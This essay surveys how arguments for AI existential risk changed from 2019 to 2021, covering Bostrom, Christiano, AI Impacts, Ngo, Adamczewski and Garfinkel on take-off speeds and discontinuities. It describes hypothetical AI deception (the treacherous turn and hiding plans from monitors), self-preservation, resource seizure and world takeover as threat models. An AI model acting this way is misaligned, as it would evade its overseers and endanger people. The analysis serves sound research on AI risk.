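# Rebuilding the case for AI existential risk without an intelligence explosion, 2019–2021

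## The argument before 2019 and the premises it rested on

The case for existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) holds that people may build AI systems more capable than themselves, give those systems the wrong goals, and permanently lose control of the future. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", applies it to threats of extinction and to anything else that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of intelligent life from Earth (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)*, 2014). A future in which people live comfortably while machines decide everything important could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

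The statistician I. J. Good in 1965, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, and Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the argument its best-known early form. All three took seriously the idea that AI would improve abruptly once machines could improve machines. Between 2018 and 2020 several researchers, some of them sympathetic to the concern, showed how much of the argument depended on that idea. Between 2019 and 2021 others rebuilt the argument without it.

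### From Good to Bostrom

Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

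Yudkowsky adopted the idea of an intelligence explosion but doubted that the machine would be docile. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, he argued that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast because it could rewrite the functions that do its thinking. Humans have improved their tools and knowledge for millennia, but with much the same brains. Yudkowsky also warned against expecting a machine to want what people want. He pointed to old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed the alien would find her attractive because they treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the mind of the observer.

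Bostrom's book joined the explosion to a worked-out account of what a superintelligent machine would do with its abilities. It is the fullest statement of the argument. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, noted that apart from the book and Yudkowsky's essays there was very little writing on existential accidents with AI. In premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

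1. People will eventually build a machine that equals or exceeds them at intellectual work in general, including the design of AI.
2. That machine will improve itself or design better successors, and the resulting system will soon have abilities far beyond any human's.
3. Because this happens so quickly, the system will leave all rivals behind and be able to take control of the world.
4. Intelligence does not bring good values with it, so the system could have almost any final goal.
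5. Developers will find it hard to give the system the goal they intend, and tests that they run while it is weak will not reveal the failure.
6. Almost any final goal gives a powerful system reasons to gather resources and to remove threats to itself, and people are both a possible threat and a physical resource.
7. The default outcome is therefore that the system takes control and uses the world for purposes that leave out what people value, which is an existential catastrophe.

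*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reconstructs the book's central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Someone can accept that thesis and still think catastrophe unlikely overall, either because no explosion will happen or because people will do enough work beforehand to avoid the default. Bostrom allowed for such work. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised the book, the fate of humanity could come to depend on machines as the fate of many animal species now depends on humans, but humans get to make the first move.

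### Goals, means and deception

Bostrom had set out the premises about goals two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). There he defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His examples include a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which a machine can apply to counting sand as well as to curing disease. He leaves open whether a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them, but a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still be very good at achieving its goals.

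The thesis is about which minds are possible, so by itself it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one. Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. The argument needs a claim like this to get from the premise that an AI could have almost any goal to the conclusion that it will probably have a bad one.

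An AI system is misaligned when it has, or acts on, goals that its designers did not intend. This can happen in at least two ways. Objective misspecification occurs when the stated goal or reward leaves out something people care about. In an example from *Superintelligence*, a system with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy behaves helpfully until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. A cleaning robot trained only in homes where everything on the floor was rubbish might learn to throw away whatever lies on the floor, including a child's toys. A better statement of the goal might have prevented the first failure but not necessarily the second, since the robot's designers may have stated their goal correctly.

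The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as power and survival, serve a wide range of final goals and so are likely to be sought. Bostrom lists five of them: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and more resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi need not value its own existence, but it will calculate more digits if nobody switches it off. Even an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to recheck that it has made 32, as long as the extra checking doesn't require it to give up anything it cares about.

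Bostrom qualified this argument by writing that a latecomer may have little to gain from expansion if others already hold the available resources, and that other powerful agents complicate the reasons for expansion in ways nobody yet fully understood. In most of the examples where a system sets out to acquire everything, the system has no serious rivals.

In a treacherous turn, a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough. Bostrom illustrates this with a story, excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Self-driving vehicles and military robots have accidents, which become rarer over many years as engineers make the systems smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a promising general system in a closed environment, finds that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more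 intelligent, and releases it. The system had reason to cooperate while its developers could still shut it down, so the good test results were weak evidence about its goals.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor or system to take control of the world. Readers discussing the idea under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, looked for historical cases. One suggested the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have survived losing a few cities too. The concept is therefore demanding, since even sole possession of the most destructive weapon ever made may not have been enough. The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive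 strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

### Five ideas about take-off

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people. Writers on the classic argument often described it as a single dramatic event with several features at once. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later pulled those features apart, because he kept meeting people who assumed that the risk required some combination of them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes five ideas:

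- A fast take-off is one that takes little time.
- A discontinuous take-off goes much faster than past trends would have predicted. A discontinuity is a jump in AI capability of that kind.
- A concentrated take-off leaves one actor, group or AI system with much more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. Many systems in many laboratories could produce it together.
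- Recursive self-improvement is one particular system's improving itself, then using its better abilities to improve itself again.

A hypothetical case shows that a take-off can be fast without being discontinuous, confined to one company or driven by AI's own contribution to AI research. Suppose that ten companies build AI, that an agreed measure of capability has doubled every three months for years, and that systems far beyond people score 256 times as high as human-level ones. If the trend continues, take-off lasts two years, which is fast by any ordinary standard. It is also continuous, since anyone could have predicted it by extending the trend. If the slowest company is one month behind the leader, the leader's systems score only about 26 per cent higher, so the take-off is also spread over many companies. Larger budgets and better chips could drive all of this growth without any help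 from AI.

Progress can also break sharply with the trend without being especially quick. If capability had been doubling every twenty years and began to double every two, the same 256-fold rise would take sixteen years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and applies the distinction to the question of how far the arguments for AI risk have really changed.

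The speed of take-off affects how much a lead matters. If the nearest competitor in the made-up case were two years behind instead of one month, the leader would have systems far more capable than people when the competitor was only reaching human level. A fast, continuous take-off can therefore concentrate capability in the leader, but only if the gap between competitors is long compared with the take-off itself.

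A fast take-off also does not require AI to improve AI. Bostrom describes a "hardware overhang", in which far more computing power exists than a new AI method needs, so whoever discovered the method could run it at large scale almost immediately.

Feedback does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *Why AI may not foom* discusses a comparison with a nuclear pile, where *k* is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. At a *k* of 0.9994, the reaction shrinks to about one four-hundredth of its original size after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.0006 it grows about four-hundredfold. Similarly, AI progress would feed on itself if each improvement led on average to slightly more than one further improvement of similar size, and would peter out if it led to slightly less than one. The post objects that this model gives little indication of how long a round would take for an AI. That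 question was still being studied in 2026, when *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* found that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Good's original paragraph is about machines that design better machines, which doesn't require any machine to change itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues restate it as a claim about machines that make themselves smarter. The difference matters because a single system is much more likely to end up without close competitors if it improves itself in private than if a whole industry's products help to design the next generation.

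### Where the argument uses a sudden jump

Several of the classic premises do not depend on how fast AI develops. A machine could have a strange final goal, and could find power useful for reaching it, even if it took many decades to develop. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), the economist Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked which parts of *Superintelligence* would fail without a discontinuity. Adamczewski found that the assumption of a discontinuity supports the book's claims about a decisive strategic advantage, trial and error, and the treacherous turn.

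A decisive strategic advantage requires one system to get far ahead of all other AI systems as well as people. Bostrom's readers tried to work out how large the lead would have to be. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would produce about ten trillion dollars' worth of output. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the KatjaGrace discussion that this is still a modest fraction of what the world produces, and that a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to take over the world. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took everyone by surprise, but without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. If progress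 is gradual and widely shared, it is more natural to expect a multipolar scenario, in which many AI systems or actors hold comparable power and none dominates.

The jump also rules out trial and error. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and changing the next design, which they could do because a crash didn't stop them from building another aircraft. In the classic argument, the first serious alignment failure happens in a system that nobody can stop or correct, so its designers must get its goals right on the first attempt, without having seen a comparable system fail. If capability rose in small steps, they could find faults in a system slightly weaker than the dangerous one and apply what they learned to its successor, though how much they would learn is a separate question.

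Deception depends on the jump less obviously. A system clever enough to see the advantage of hiding its goals is not necessarily clever enough to hide them well. If progress were gradual, we would expect some systems to spend time at that middle stage and get caught. A reader made this point in a summary posted under Adamczewski's essay, writing that people would see less capable systems fail to conceal their goals, or try to deceive and fail. Each such case would be a warning shot, an early, containable failure that shows a problem with a system's goals. In Bostrom's story, the accidents are errors of judgment by trucks and drones, and people conclude from them that AI needs to be smarter. The general system goes from harmless to unstoppable without a single failed attempt at deception.

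The case of the happy sponsor avoids the awkward middle stage differently. Until the system thinks of the electrodes, it has nothing to hide, so its good behaviour is sincere and there is no earlier deception to catch. The jump still matters when the idea occurs to it. A system that already has a decisive strategic advantage can act immediately, while a weaker one has to hide the plan from the people monitoring it until it is strong enough to carry it out, and might slip up before then.

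## The stocktakes of 2018–2019: how much depended on a sudden jump

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* and AI Impacts' review of the arguments for a sudden jump, published a day apart in February 2018, both gave reasons to doubt that AI would arrive that way. AI Impacts is the research group of Katja Grace, who had run the online reading group on Bostrom's book. If the two pieces were right, the classic argument had lost one of its premises. In 2019 the researchers Richard Ngo and Tom Adamczewski separately examined the arguments that people in the field were now using, and found that many no longer depended on a jump.

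### Christiano on the speed of take-off

Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. AI Impacts gives his categories as minutes to days for a fast take-off, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Christiano instead called a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Output must grow by about 19 per cent a year to double in four years, roughly six times the 3 per cent that Christiano took as normal. His slow take-off is therefore still very fast, and would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano disagreed with believers in a fast take-off mainly about the period before anyone builds AI as capable as people. They pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, while he expected weaker AI systems to have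 transformed the world already.

Christiano reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build one that is slightly less capable. He expected the slightly worse system to affect economic growth and military power almost as much. He thought this kind of reasoning had a very good record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

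Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky granted that a powerful technology nearly always has a precursor, but denied that the precursor has nearly the same effect. An AI might contain nineteen of the twenty ideas its successor needs and still achieve very little. He asked for an example of an earlier paper that had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and led to a currency with a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that gradual improvement can produce a sudden change in behaviour, because a system that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

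Christiano thought the best argument for a jump came from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, but only humans build power stations. If an AI slightly below human level were about as useful as a chimpanzee, AI's impact could go from negligible to overwhelming in one short step. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for individual reproductive success, not for skill at science, technology or passing on knowledge. Individuals gain little from teaching the next generation, and evolution does not select traits for their future benefits. A small change could therefore bring a huge gain in abilities that evolution had not been improving. AI developers aim at usefulness all along, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

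Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but "far from fully convincing". He split it into two claims. He gave a 50 per cent probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent to the second, that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. On the first, he pointed out that culture may become useful quite abruptly. Raising the success rate of each attempt to copy a skill from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average number of attempts before someone gets it wrong, from ten to twenty. On the second, he recalled that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on their limits. If researchers overlook an idea until they have far more computing power to use with it, its discovery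 could cause a bigger jump.

Yudkowsky objected that a difference between evolution and AI research gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. In evolution, changes to relatively few genes produced an animal that could do nuclear physics, so a small change in design can bring very broad abilities. This is good evidence that such changes exist, but it doesn't show whether narrower AI systems will already have transformed the economy by the time researchers find one.

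*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects to the definition in terms of world output because AI could develop gradually for years and have little effect on the economy until it was almost transformative. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. If people produce one unit a year, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before the start of that doubling, AI produced almost nothing, so the total had already grown from about one unit to two. With a little growth in human output, this is a full doubling in four years, so the take-off counts as slow.

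If AI output instead quadrupled every year, the same model would produce a take-off that was fast by Christiano's definition but involved no discontinuity, because output would still be following its trend. He had given fast take-off a 30 per cent chance when he wrote the essay, and raised that to 40–50 per cent in this later discussion. Most of the increase came from cases close to his boundary between fast and slow, and he put the chance of the most abrupt scenarios below 10 per cent.

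### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers more directly how likely a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The review starts from the claim that large jumps are rare in technology, then goes through eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception. One of these is human evolution, and AI Impacts responds to it much as Christiano does.

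Another argument for a sudden jump is that software is easy to copy. Once one AGI exists there could soon be millions, which sounds like a jump in the amount of intelligence in the world. AI Impacts replies that audio players are easy to copy too. A new player can spread to every computer almost at once, but it replaces a slightly worse one that was already there. Copying can make an existing jump matter more, but it's hard to see how it could create one.

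Steady technical progress might also cause a sudden jump by crossing a threshold, as when boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers with the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money.

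The review treats an intelligence explosion similarly. Feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs a reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent. AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing, but called the question open and listed evidence that would change its mind.

AI Impacts collected evidence for the claim that jumps are rare in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, found historical data on a relevant measure, and extended the earlier trend. They then expressed each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity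 of 95 years.

They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Many of the trends were noisy, however, and a departure from a noisy trend is not very surprising. Only ten events produced a jump that was both worth at least a century of progress and clearly outside the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

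- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a single span
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air
- nuclear weapons
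- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at unusually high temperatures

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a jump of this kind. That share is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies and found a big jump in 12. Its author guessed that about four of the 50 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, though a commenter thought even this might be too high. Grace came to believe jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

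Whether progress appears to jump depends heavily on what is measured. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend on average, while other measures had 0.7. Economic value should therefore rise more smoothly than many technical measures of AI, as Christiano expected.

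The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows that thresholds can cause jumps. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record speed then rose about fourfold in one flight.

Only two of the trends came from AI: chess ratings and image-recognition accuracy. Neither showed a jump equal to ten or more years of progress, though the image data covered only two earlier years. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a counterexample because it broke the trend in Go while adding few new ideas to earlier AI.

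The ten-year cutoff also makes the count less informative about AI. If AI capability doubled every three months, a jump worth two years of progress would multiply it by 256. That could give one developer an enormous lead, but AI Impacts would not count it.

### Ngo's six arguments

In January 2019 Ngo went to a conference on beneficial AGI and was struck by how differently people there explained why AI safety mattered. He had assumed that they were describing parts of the same idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* he separated at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest:

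1. **Maximisers are dangerous.** A superintelligent AI will pursue some goal as far as it can, people cannot write down a goal that captures what they value, and the AI will improve too quickly for them to correct the mistake.
2. **The target loading problem.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they would not know how to build an agent that tries to do it, just as evolution selected humans for spreading their genes and got creatures who want many other things.
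3. **The prosaic alignment problem.** AI built without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence comes to run the economy, and competition punishes any company or country that slows down to align its systems.
4. **The human safety problem.** Nobody knows of a person or institution whose values would stay acceptable through a very long period of absolute power, so an AI that faithfully follows human values might still bring about a bad future.
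5. **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** Obedient AI could help people to make terrible weapons or set up a lasting dictatorship, and hackers or software errors could turn it to destructive ends.
6. **Large impacts.** AGI will probably change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and may leave humans as the second most intelligent species, so it is worth trying to influence how that goes.

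The first argument is Yudkowsky and Bostrom's, and it is the only one of the six that relies on AI improving too fast for anyone to react. The third, which Ngo took from Christiano, also involves rapid change, but the AI systems gain control by earning money and political influence, and none has to leap ahead of the others.

Ngo was unsure whether having so many arguments was a good sign. Several independent reasons ought to make a conclusion more likely, but weak arguments are easy to invent. He warned that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, its members may be looking for ways to defend what they already believe. He also gave an analogy that points the other way, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have worried about deliberate use, accidental detonation, a larger chain reaction than expected, or political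 instability. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have disagreed about all of these dangers and still been right to worry.

Some early members of the field thought it was unfair to accuse the field of changing its reasons for concern. One replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been there from the beginning. In particular, people had wanted a single AI to take charge partly because they feared that competition among many systems would end badly.

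Ngo then offered three explanations for the change. New people might have entered the field because of the original arguments, disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because readers had misunderstood the proponents or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs too much. He doubted that any one of these explained the whole change. He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, but the third would not.

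A critic answered that any important field would have some newcomers who disagree and some veterans who change their minds, so only an unusual number should count against it. Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he expected, and that this had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". How much the changes should count against the arguments depends on how much more a mistaken field would revise its arguments than a sound one would. In the nuclear case, a sound concern could easily have gone through several revisions, so the difference may be small.

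Another reader suggested that recent successes in AI had also made it easier to believe that people could build a superintelligent system directly, without needing an AI that did most of the work by improving itself. If so, an argument for AI risk could leave out the intelligence explosion. Ngo later came to see the first three arguments and the "second species" version of the sixth as parts of a single argument.

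### Adamczewski's three features

Adamczewski's May 2019 essay started from *Superintelligence* and sorted later arguments by what they shared with it. Adamczewski identified three features of the book's argument: alignment as the source of the risk, the assumption of a discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely.

Christiano and Grace kept the focus on alignment but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. On their view, AI systems with the wrong goals could spread through the economy and gradually displace human values, which Christiano described more concretely in 2019. They seemed undecided about whether to call this an existential risk, so they had also weakened the book's conclusion.

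Other writers dropped alignment as well and worried instead that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. None of these worries depends much on a sudden jump, but Adamczewski thought they rarely involved existential harm.

He complained that the newer arguments generally came with less detail than the old ones. Bostrom had written a book, while the case for a gradual catastrophe consisted largely of a few blog posts. It was also unclear which argument motivated the people working on AI risk. This mattered because someone worried about a sudden takeover would fund different work from someone worried about war between great powers. A sceptic could also spend a long time refuting an argument that few people in the field still relied on.

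The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for a newsletter, explained why the gradual argument does not require a sudden jump. A system must be far ahead of the next most capable system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but AI systems need only be far ahead of people for people to lose control of the future. If ten companies had similarly capable systems that far surpassed people, none of the systems could easily defeat the rest. People might still have little say in what happened next if all of those systems had goals that conflicted with human values.

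Shah agreed that nobody had worked this out in detail. He said it was unclear why people wouldn't fix misalignment while the systems were still weak, though he suspected that a fix might be hard to find and that companies would keep using systems that were "aligned enough". Any important technology might help dictators or start wars, and proponents of the remaining arguments had not shown what was special about AI.

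### Whether the arguments really shifted

One reader of Adamczewski's essay thought it had left out a common position. Many people who worried about a sudden jump had always given it less than a 50 per cent chance, sometimes much less, but thought it worth preparing for because so much was at stake. A 10 per cent chance of a jump, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe after one, gives a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe without any newer argument. Christiano's own estimate of a 30 per cent chance of a fast take-off was high enough to justify some preparation. However, this defence gives up the third feature of Bostrom's argument, because a catastrophe that follows from an unlikely jump is itself unlikely.

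Another reader suggested that the membership of the field had changed more than anyone's opinions. Some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main danger from AI, but the AI safety community did not yet include them. The same reader noted that the old and new concerns don't divide neatly by whether they involve a jump. Early writers worried that an AI might not keep its values when it modified itself, which could be a problem at any speed. Arms races are a newer concern, but countries have more reason to race if they expect sudden progress to reward whoever achieves it first.

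*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people had become less confident in a discontinuity but had kept their other basic assumptions. Carlsmith took a similar view in 2021. He saw some shift in places, but wrote that for him and others he knew the basic argument had been "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reasons to disempower people. He did not consider a discontinuous or concentrated take-off essential to this argument.

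Carlsmith's description fits both Bostrom and Christiano, so he is right that the central worry survived. But having a reason to take power doesn't make an AI able to take it. *Superintelligence* used the jump to explain how an AI would become able to overpower everyone, and why nobody would have discovered and corrected its goals beforehand. Without the jump, both needed another explanation, and in 2019 those explanations were still mostly sketches.

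## Garfinkel's critique of the classic arguments, 2018–2020

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became interested in AI risk because he found *Superintelligence* convincing, but he later came to doubt its central argument. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, he warned that the movement was shifting its focus towards AI without having examined the reasons closely. Many people had dismissed Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but very few sceptical experts had written detailed critiques of their arguments.

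Garfinkel did this himself in a longer document and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Lempel and colleagues recorded the interview about a year before they released it in July 2020, so it mostly reflects what he thought in 2019. Like Christiano and AI Impacts before him, Garfinkel questioned the sudden jump. He also objected to how the classic argument uses the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, an objection that would matter even if AI developed slowly.

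### The brain in a box

Garfinkel borrowed the phrase "brain in a box" from Yudkowsky to describe how many writers imagined AGI would arrive. In this scenario, people have only narrow AI systems for some years, such as self-driving cars and programs that spot diseases in images, and these don't change the world much. Then, within a day or perhaps a month, somebody has one system that is about as good as a person at nearly every kind of thinking.

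In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Garfinkel distinguished a "sudden emergence", in which the first AGI arrives abruptly, from an "explosive aftermath", in which it then rapidly becomes far more capable. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* notes that people who predict a "hard take-off" often leave it unclear which they mean. Garfinkel thought that writers had argued at length for an explosive aftermath but had mostly taken a sudden emergence for granted. He could not remember anything in *Superintelligence* that compared a sudden emergence with a more gradual alternative.

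In Garfinkel's alternative scenario, AI keeps improving gradually, as it already had been. Each year it could do a few more things that only people had been able to do. One year it beat the best human at chess, and another year it matched an ordinary person at recognising some kinds of image. The range of tasks a single system can do, the length of time over which it plans and its ability to work without supervision might all grow just as gradually. By the time someone builds the first system that can do everything a person can, AI may have been better than people at most of those things for years, and the new system would exist alongside many other highly capable ones.

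The classic argument depends on the first AGI having no close competitors. Lempel asked whether a jump in capabilities might begin later, once a single system was more powerful than all other AI put together. Garfinkel replied that a system could get into that position only if it had already jumped ahead of the others.

He also took seriously his colleague Eric Drexler's suggestion that very general systems might never become important. It was easier to build one program for each Atari game than a single program that played them all, and both workers and the cells of large organisms have tended to specialise. Large language models have since made Drexler's suggestion look less likely, because developers now use one general model for work that would once have needed many separate programs. They don't count against Garfinkel's gradual alternative in the same way, because generality can also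 increase gradually.

Lempel also objected that if narrow systems became good at programming AI, they might quickly produce an AGI, which would bring back the jump. Garfinkel answered that applied science involves many different tasks. Making better computer chips, for example, requires designing them, building factories and finding materials, and he expected AI to take over such tasks a few at a time. Soren's *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, based on two sessions of the AISafety.com reading group, argued that Lempel should have pressed Garfinkel here, because he had asked about programming AI and Garfinkel had answered about doing science. Lempel agreed. The complaint is fair, since programming requires no factories and AI could automate it long before chip-making. Whether this would cause an explosion depends on how much AI can improve through software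 alone.

In the interview Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10 per cent, and called the figure "somewhat made up". But he gave at least a one-in-three chance that the world would eventually change radically faster than it does now, because AI could remove a limit on economic growth. Growth depends partly on how many people can do research, and a richer economy can't simply manufacture more people. If AI did the research, the economy could use its output to produce more researchers. If change did speed up this much, he thought there was a less than 5 per cent chance that the shift to the faster pace would take two years or less. Technology changes far faster now than it did a few centuries ago, but that acceleration took hundreds of years.

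Some people who expected a jump argued from computing power. If AI progress depends mainly on computing power, and developers already train systems with nearly as much as a human brain uses, then AI that can do everything people do may be only a few years away. Since existing systems could do so little of it, progress would have to be abrupt. Garfinkel did not follow every step of this argument. He complained more generally that nobody had set out the case for a jump properly, and he knew of no piece longer than a page that used human evolution to argue for one. One response was that he should give such arguments more weight until someone refuted them. A short argument can be correct, but it's hard to find a mistake in one whose steps nobody has written down.

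A later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, supplies some of the missing detail. It argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple "core of intelligence", that the human brain proves such a thing can exist, and that AI built on it would need very little computing power to train. The brain is good evidence that general intelligence is possible. But sudden emergence also requires that the first machine to work this way match a person almost as soon as it works at all, and the brain is weaker evidence for that.

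A smaller jump might also be dangerous. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread Garfinkel opened after the interview came out, one participant imagined a world where humans manage many powerful narrow systems. The first AGI could replace the human managers, and a lead of a few months might be enough for it to take control. Garfinkel replied that AI would probably take over management gradually too, but he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get far ahead.

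He also agreed that many badly misaligned AGIs would be an existential risk even if none of them dominated. He wrote that people should not expect the systems to hold one another in check, any more than endangered gorillas should count on warring communities to do so. He thought gradual progress helped mainly by giving people warnings and chances for trial and error.

### Goals and abilities that develop together

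Garfinkel thought the orthogonality thesis answered critics, who often ask why a machine clever enough to take over the world would be stupid enough to fill it with paperclips. But he disagreed with a view of AI development that often accompanies the thesis, in which somebody first has a highly capable system and then has to give it a goal. In his talk he illustrated this view with a factory owner who finds a superintelligent machine on the doorstep, with a slot for its goal. The owner puts in "maximize paperclip production", and the machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Yudkowsky similarly asked how to get a superintelligent system to move a strawberry to a plate without blowing up the world. On this view, researchers must learn how to specify good goals before anyone builds the machine.

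Developers who use machine learning work in roughly the opposite order. They choose a way of giving feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it responds to that feedback. At first it may behave almost at random, so it makes little sense to ask what it is trying to do. As training makes it better at something, it also begins to act as if doing that were its goal. Garfinkel used "goal" loosely enough to include a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at a steady temperature. The metal strip inside the thermostat makes it act as if it had this goal and also enables it to achieve it.

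His main example is a robot that cleans houses. Suppose its developers reward it, in simulation, for reducing the amount of dust. The robot might learn to throw away dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. The developers could add a rule about which objects to keep, but they would struggle to write one that covered everything a good cleaner knows. Nobody would want this robot at home, so to make a useful one, the developers need a better way to convey what people want, such as having it learn from human judgements of its behaviour. In the thread, Garfinkel added that the developers would notice their mistake well before the robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it could use a door knob.

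If he is right, the deadline largely disappears. Developers who couldn't give a system good goals also couldn't make it useful, so slow progress on alignment would hold back the systems that people deploy. The risk of an accident could be low even if alignment is very hard.

Garfinkel had similar doubts about the roughly ten pages of *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom describes machines that take commands such as "make us happy" literally. He could not see how developers would produce such a machine. A system that learned from examples of people following instructions, or from people's ratings of how well it followed them, would presumably learn to interpret instructions in the ordinary way. Machine learning had already produced systems that recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down exactly how to do either.

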